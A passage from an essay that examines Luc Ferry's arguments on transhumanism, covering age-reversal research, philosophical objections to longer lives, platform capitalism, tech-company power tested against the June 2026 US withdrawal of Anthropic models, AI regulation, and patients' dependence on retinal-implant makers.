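Complete reprogramming is dangerous in a living animal because it erases a cell's specialised identity, and a heart whose muscle cells became embryonic again could not pump blood. When Spanish researchers switched on all four genes in living mice in 2013, the mice developed teratomas, tumours that contain a mix of different tissues. Kahn had warned of this kind of harm. Reprogramming also cannot bring back neurons that have already died. Some damage also builds up in proteins as sugars attach to them over the years. Calico's researchers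 have used enzymes to reverse this kind of damage (Trabosh, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Reversal of protein chemical aging by enzymatic deglycation*). A treatment for ageing might need many such repairs.

Biologists now try "partial" reprogramming, in which they switch the genes on for a limited time so that a cell becomes younger but remains the same type of cell. In 2023 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that this had increased the remaining lifespan of very old mice by 109 per cent. The mice were already 124 weeks old, and the treated ones lived about eighteen more weeks while the untreated ones lived about nine, so total lifespan rose by only 7 per cent. For a person who would otherwise die at 85, that would mean about six more years.

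### The first patients

In 2025 a Kyoto team published a trial in which surgeons gave seven people with Parkinson's disease new nerve cells grown from a donor's reprogrammed cells. The new cells survived, produced dopamine and formed no tumours, and four of the six patients assessed for benefit moved better when off their medication. The result supports Ferry's hope of repairing worn-out organs with stem cells, even in the brain. But the donor's cells were reprogrammed in a laboratory, and the treatment did not make the patients' own cells any younger.

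The first attempt to rejuvenate cells inside a person began in April 2026 in Glendale, California, where an ophthalmologist injected a gene therapy called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies. He had advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In the treatment, described in Ledford's *World-first* (2026), a harmless virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, doxycycline, so doctors can switch them off. The same three genes had restored some sight in mice in 2020. Life Biosciences (2026), which runs the trial, designed it mainly to test safety, but it also measures vision.

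Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the company presented results for its first three patients in October, and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. Oleg Lishchuk (2026) gives the details on the Russian science site N + 1. Each patient received the lowest dose in one eye and took doxycycline for 56 days. None had a serious side effect. Two of the three did better on a standard test of how well they noticed faint lights at many points in their field of vision. At 28 per cent or more of those points, they gained over four decibels, enough to detect a light about two and a half times fainter than before. The trial's safety board has recommended tripling the dose.

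The results are encouraging, but the trial was very small and had no control group. Scores on this test also vary between visits, especially in people with glaucoma. Even if the improvement is real, it may not mean that the cells are younger. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, told Ledford that whether they are is a bigger question than whether the treatment helps. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a preventive medicine company, warned that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high. He thought the eye was a sensible place to start because harm there is less likely to be fatal. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who helped invent ER-100, hopes it will be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether, but his company's chief scientist says the company is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now.

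So Ferry was right that this is science and not science fiction. The evidence he could cite in 2023 came only from cells, but three years later it also came from patients. None of this work has yet shown that people can live longer, let alone to 150.

### Cicero or Rousseau

Ferry separates the question of whether a much longer life would be desirable from whether it is possible. He contrasts two authors on whether it would be desirable. The first, Cicero, argues in *On Old Age* that living well means living in accordance with nature, which is unlikely to have arranged the rest of life well and its end badly. He compares life to fruit that ripens and then drops, and says that resisting this would be as senseless as the Giants' war against the gods. He also asks why old age should be less of a burden to someone who lived for 800 years than to someone who lived for 80.

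Ferry sides with Rousseau, who asks in his *Discourse on Inequality* why only human beings are liable to become imbecile. Human beings can lose in old age everything they gained through "perfectibility", the capacity to go on improving, while an animal has acquired nothing that it could lose. Ferry argues that if freedom and lifelong learning make us human, then old age is an obstacle to both.

Cicero's remark about 800 years does not apply to Ferry, who wants to prolong youth rather than old age. Ferry also doesn't believe that nature is divine, so he has no reason to obey it. But Cicero adds that even a short life is long enough to live wisely and honourably, and one can agree with that without believing in gods. Rousseau is an awkward ally for Ferry because, in the same passage, he calls perfectibility the source of all human misfortunes. Ferry also exaggerates when he says that age gradually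 takes back everything life has given us. Speed of reasoning declines from early adulthood, but vocabulary and general knowledge usually hold up into people's sixties or later.

Ferry hopes that longer lives might make humanity less stupid and less savage, but they might also keep the same people in charge. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died early, newcomers published more in the scientists' fields, often with great success. Longer careers benefit the people who have them but may hold back those who come after.

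In 2016 Ferry himself worried about whether people who hardly ever died would grow bored and lazy, or tire of love affairs. He remarked that a book or a film without an end has no meaning. The best-known version of the worry about boredom comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 about Elina Makropulos, a character who takes an elixir at 42 and finds everything tedious three hundred years later. But in 2023 Ferry hoped for lives of 150 years, which is less than half Elina's age, and such lives still end. These worries count much more against immortality than against the longer life he defends.

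Ferry's practical worries apply to living to 150 as well. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 has 45 working years to pay for 20 years of retirement. If she lived to 150, she would have to work until 110 to keep the same proportion. Good health might make that possible, if people were still willing. Ferry's question about children is also practical, because with a steady number of births, raising the average lifespan from 80 to 150 would almost double the population. Births would have to fall by nearly half to prevent this. Ferry trusts that people who love life would be ingenious enough to solve such problems. That is plausible for boredom, which each person can deal with alone, but pensions and births require whole societies to agree.

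Unequal access is the most serious difficulty, because it conflicts with one of Ferry's own reasons for supporting transhumanism. He wants medicine to correct the injustice of the genetic lottery, but if only the rich can pay, money will decide who benefits. Luxturna, an earlier gene therapy for a rare form of blindness, went on sale in the United States in 2018 at $850,000 for both eyes. Tritsch and Mariani acknowledge in CNRS Le journal that prices may fall sharply, as the price of DNA sequencing has, but find it hard to see how humanity would avoid splitting into two classes. In 2016 Ferry also predicted "more and more unbearable" inequalities. By 2023 he was stressing how much the welfare state had already achieved, and said he knew no doctor who treated patients differently according to their wealth. He may be right about doctors, but France's national statistics office calculated in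 2018 that the richest 5 per cent of French men could expect to live thirteen years longer than the poorest 5 per cent.

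## Free-market politics and the power of a few technology companies

In *La revolución transhumanista*, Ferry finds a liberalism behind transhumanism that is sometimes mixed with social democracy and sometimes outright "ultraliberal". In France, a *libéral* wants free markets and a limited state and is usually on the right, whereas an American liberal is usually on the left. *Ultralibéral* is a hostile label for people who want almost no state regulation of markets. The closest English word is "libertarian", but many libertarians choose that name for themselves, and they want the state out of private life as well as business.

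Ferry also uses "ultraliberal" for the fantasy that everything scientifically possible should become real. The movement's libertarian side starts from a person's right to decide about her own body, which some transhumanists call "morphological freedom". John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this right in *On Liberty* (1859): "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill's principle easily covers an adult who wants an implant, but not parents who edit an embryo, because somebody else lives with the result of their choice.

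The social-democratic side concerns who pays. Suppose doctors can correct a mutated gene. A strict free-marketeer wants the state to let people buy the treatment, while a social democrat wants public insurance to provide it to everyone who needs it. Ferry took his slogan "from chance to choice" from *From Chance to Choice: Genetics and Justice*, which he calls a founding text of the movement. The slogan sounds like the free-marketeer's, but the book is about what a just society owes to people who do badly in the genetic lottery.

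Vilaça names Allen Buchanan, one of the four, as an opponent of leaving enhancement to the market. Another is James Hughes, an American sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association and argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hughes wants governments to check that enhancements are safe and public health systems to make them available to all. This position is not ultraliberal, though one can doubt that any state could afford it. Hughes fits Ferry's 2016 portrait because it includes social democracy.

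Some of Ferry's readers overlook this mixture. Le Quotidien du Médecin traces both subjects of the 2016 book to an "Anglo-Saxon" ideology of free enterprise, whose followers think that people should do whatever they can do and that the state should not interfere. It counts Mill among the ideology's forerunners, although Mill wanted the state to make education compulsory.

Vilaça traces transhumanism to Britain rather than the United States, and notes that Nick Bostrom and Max More, the first two transhumanists Ferry cites in his opening chapter, both have Oxford connections. Julian Huxley, who spread the movement's name in the 1950s, was an Englishman who believed in planning and became the first head of UNESCO. But More moved to California, where he co-founded the Extropy Institute, and its early principles favoured "spontaneous order" over central control. Ferry's claim that the movement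 was born in the United States in the 1990s is roughly true of this organised, libertarian branch, but not of the idea itself.

### Uber, Airbnb and Jeremy Rifkin

Ferry gives four reasons for discussing enhancement in the same book as the sharing economy, in which people can, for example, hire a bicycle in Paris instead of owning one. Both movements use digital technologies such as big data, and both want to turn fate into choice. Both also attract people who want to free themselves from inherited constraints, including "makers", who produce their own furniture or electricity and sometimes want to escape national laws as well. Finally, he sees both as part of the long history of Western democracies, where people have been able to decide more and more for themselves since the Enlightenment.

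Vilaça answers that the platform economy has no intrinsic connection with transhumanism, and transhumanism hardly appears in Ferry's chapter on the platform economy. But he accepts that the two can be connected, and that the connection matters when governments decide what limits to set. His objection seems right. Airlines and hospitals use big data too, and contraception and divorce also turned fate into choice. A public laboratory could develop a gene therapy in a country without platforms like Uber.

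The pairing works better as a warning to governments. Ferry's example is UberPop, a service that let drivers without a professional licence carry passengers for money. The French government banned it, which he compared to stopping the Amazon River with a tea strainer. He predicted that the ban would not last long, but Uber suspended UberPop in France in July 2015 and did not revive it. The company carried on with licensed drivers, and in 2020 France's highest civil court ruled that one of them had been an employee. Ferry was right that Uber would spread, but he underestimated how much ordinary law could restrict it.

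Ferry's main opponent in this part of the book is Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economics and technology. In *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), Rifkin starts from marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit of something. Competition pushes prices down towards marginal cost. Once a song or a lesson is online, another copy costs almost nothing, so its price and the profit on it should fall close to zero. Rifkin expects cheap renewable energy and 3D printing to extend this to physical goods. People would then share more and own less, and by the middle of the century capitalism would no longer dominate the economy.

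Ferry thinks that the same technologies lead to "hypercapitalism". People now rent out the spare room they used to leave empty or the car they used to lend to a friend. The platforms turn private things into merchandise, weaken the rules that protected established trades, and make large profits from services that users naively believe to be free. Rifkin, with whom Ferry disagrees, welcomes sharing because he expects it to push the market aside. Le Quotidien du Médecin nearly reverses their disagreement by describing Rifkin as the champion of this extreme deregulation.

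Ferry's argument about Uber and Airbnb is stronger than Rifkin's. A car journey still requires fuel and a driver's time, so its marginal cost is well above zero. Matching one more passenger with a driver costs almost nothing, but competition has not driven Uber's commission down to zero. Passengers want the app with the most drivers, and drivers want the one with the most passengers, which makes it hard for a new app to compete. Rifkin's theory fits Wikipedia much better, because volunteers write it and nobody pays to read it.

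Ferry also asked in 2016 whether robots and platforms would bring the end of work, or at least replace employees with self-employed people of uncertain status. His 2025 book on AI takes up the related subject of companies with no employees. Hiring a car instead of owning one may well be a liberation for the user, and Ferry specifies that he is taking the user's point of view, which the driver may not share.

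### Are the companies richer than most states?

Ferry wrote in 2023 that he had always defended economic liberalism as the only system that produces wealth. But he also calls himself a republican, which in France suggests someone who expects the state to define the common good. He says the state embodies the general interest, "or at least should", against the private interests that dominate civil society. He therefore distrusts the American technology giants and their Chinese counterparts, such as Alibaba and Tencent. He calls them "monstrous" oligopolies that have become richer and more powerful than most states, and fears that they can bypass national politics and extend their domination over the world.

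People often support this claim by comparing a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). In January 2026 the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, passed $4 trillion, while France's GDP is about $3.4 trillion a year. This doesn't make Alphabet richer than France, because the two figures measure different things. Market value is the price of all the company's shares, which reflects the profits investors expect for decades to come, and GDP is what a country produces in a single year.

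Revenue and state budgets are easier to compare, because both measure money coming in over a year.

| | Approximate annual revenue |
|---|---|
| French public bodies, including social security (2024) | $1,600 billion |
| Amazon (2025) | $717 billion |
| Alphabet (2025) | $403 billion |
| IBM (2025) | $68 billion |

On these figures, France takes in four times as much as Alphabet. But only about twenty governments collect more than Alphabet does, so Ferry's "most states" is literally correct. It holds even for IBM, the smallest of the six American companies he lists, because most states are small or poor. It also holds for the supermarket chain Walmart, which has sales of about $700 billion, so high revenue alone does not show that a company will take over the direction of human evolution. Companies also can't spend their revenue freely. Amazon spent most of its $717 billion on goods, deliveries,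 data centres and staff, and kept about $78 billion as profit.

A company can get round a state without being richer than it. In 2016 the European Commission found that Ireland had let Apple pay an effective tax rate of 0.005 per cent on certain European profits in 2014. Ireland sided with Apple because it wanted to remain attractive to foreign companies. The case lasted until 2024, when the EU's highest court ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion from Apple. Apple had benefited from competition between states, which Ferry fears will allow companies to bypass national politics. The case also supports his view that countries need to set limits together, because Ireland would not have set them alone.

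### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

Events in 2026 challenged Ferry's other claim, that these companies escape all political control. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI which stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and the related, publicly available Fable 5.

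The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Lawfare reports that the United States had previously applied such controls to the chips used to train AI, but never to a model. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

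The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner, who wrote the analysis for the centre-left think tank, concludes that Washington now licenses the most powerful models in practice. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative AEI, also describes an "ad hoc licensing regime".

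So the strongest form of Ferry's claim is false. A government removed a leading company's best products from the world market with a single letter. That week the French news site Atlantico asked whether the technology giants or the states were stronger. Great wealth evidently does not guarantee political power. Atlantico's *Néo-féodalisme planétaire* (2026) observes that Anthropic had lost to the US administration with only a minor effect on its valuation, and that Elon Musk had earlier kept his fortune despite failing to impose his politics on the White House.

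But Ferry wants the state to control companies because it should represent the general interest, and the June episode is poor evidence that it does. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". The government had set no threshold for when a model was too dangerous and had done no formal testing. It apparently acted on a report from Amazon that someone could get round the model's safeguards, so one of the technology giants Ferry discusses may have prompted the action against a smaller company. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing a critic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export law allowed the order.

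The secrecy continued after the controls ended. Officials completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in August, but in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that they had still not published it by mid-October. Outsiders could not be certain which models it covered. In an earlier analysis, Conner imagines a government giving its own party's campaigners early access to a new model and refusing it to their rivals. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a secret system would make it hard to detect. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide for disclosure and court review.

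A French company that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision in Washington, in which no French voter or minister had any say. Ferry expected private companies to escape the control of national politics, but here the model's maker obeyed one national government, and other countries had no influence. Even Washington's control had limits. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run on their own machines, and a government cannot recall such a model by writing to its maker.

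### Regulation between prohibition and laissez-faire

Ferry rejects a total ban because he thinks nobody would resist a cure. He asks who could seriously object if doctors could eliminate Alzheimer's or Huntington's disease by irreversibly altering the human genome. He also rejects laissez-faire, because it might lead to hybrids of human, machine and animal with nothing human left in them.

Ferry found this middle course in a 2009 study for the European Parliament, one of four official reports he discusses in his introduction. The earliest, a 2002 American report, urged massive investment and warned that less scrupulous countries might otherwise get ahead. The US President's Council on Bioethics replied in 2003 that medicine should keep to therapy, and a 2004 European Commission report favoured social and political improvements over biological ones. The 2009 study tried to weigh the dangers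 against the benefits, and recommended a European body to work out common rules. This recommendation is more specific than Ferry's own call for "intelligent" international limits.

Ferry is much better at explaining why regulation will be difficult than how it should work. New technologies develop faster than parliaments work, few politicians or voters understand them, and the companies behind them have enormous lobbying power. He doesn't say who should write the rules, who should enforce them, or what should happen to a country that refuses. The French language makes this omission easier to overlook. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, points out that French has two words where English has only "regulation". *Réglementation* usually means written rules, while *régulation* can mean any continuing effort to keep a system in balance, so a writer can call for *régulation* without having a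 particular rule in mind.

Europe already has a rule on modifying embryos, and it conflicts with Ferry's view. The Oviedo Convention, which France ratified in 2011, permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants. Repairing a defective gene in an embryo that will become a child would normally alter the genome of that child's descendants too. Ferry sees no reasonable grounds for refusing such repairs, so he would have to argue for changing the convention. He would also need to get the United States and China to join it, which neither has done.

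Europe has gone further with AI. In 2016 Ferry complained that European democracies said almost nothing about the new technologies. Since then the EU has adopted the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on the makers of riskier systems and leaves most other systems alone. This is close to the middle course he recommends. The European Commission has had broad powers to investigate companies under the act since 2 August 2026, according to Atlantico's *Watermarking, ChatGPT surveillé* (2026), but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Companies oppose such rules, and Ifri (2026), a French institute of international relations, also describes a systematic campaign by the Trump administration to deregulate technology in Europe as well as at home.

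Vilaça agrees with Ferry that market self-regulation could produce worse inequalities than today's, and he wants some of the techniques regulated before they exist. He admits that he has no plan either, and he has little hope that states or international bodies will have the power, or even the interest, to restrain the companies. Since June 2026, lack of power has seemed a smaller obstacle than lack of interest, at least in Washington.

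### Can the project be separated from its owners?

In his 2023 article, Ferry says "without reservation" that the power of the technology giants troubles him. But he calls transhumanism, which they fund, a democratic project, whoever finances it in the United States or China. He argues that it moves people from heteronomy (what the outside world imposes on them) to autonomy (what they freely choose). He adds that transhumanism is a project in its own right and would continue in laboratories around the world without the giants.

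Ferry uses "democratic" to mean that individuals have more choices. In the more usual sense, a project is democratic if the people it affects have a say in how it is run. A research programme that a few billionaires direct is not democratic in that sense, however much freedom it eventually brings. Ferry wrote in 2016 that the new technologies easily escape ordinary democratic procedures. This doesn't contradict his calling the project democratic, but together the two statements make its democratic character depend on regulation, which he leaves vague.

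The history of the science supports his view of the laboratories. Yamanaka reprogrammed his cells at Kyoto University, and much of the early work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR also came from universities. If Google gave up research on ageing, biologists would carry on. But a company usually holds the patent on a treatment and sets its price, and its power over patients does not always end once they have paid. Nobody can take back a corrected gene, but an implant may need repairs, spare parts and new software for as long as the patient lives.

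Ferry's favourite example, the retinal chip, shows how much patients can depend on the company that makes their implant. Retina Implant, a German company that made such chips, closed in 2019. An American company, Second Sight, stopped making a similar device the same year and soon dismissed most of its staff. In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people around the world had Second Sight's implants in their eyes and that the technology was obsolete. If something broke, they could lose their artificial sight for good.

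These patients had escaped a fate set by a genetic disease but had come to depend on the finances of a small company, which in Ferry's own terms is still heteronomy. His comparison with marriage for love fails here, because a marriage does not depend on a manufacturer's support. Ferry's limits concern what doctors may do to a human body, but patients with eye implants also need rules about what the maker owes them afterwards. A law could require implant makers to set money aside for repairs, or to hand over their designs if they close.
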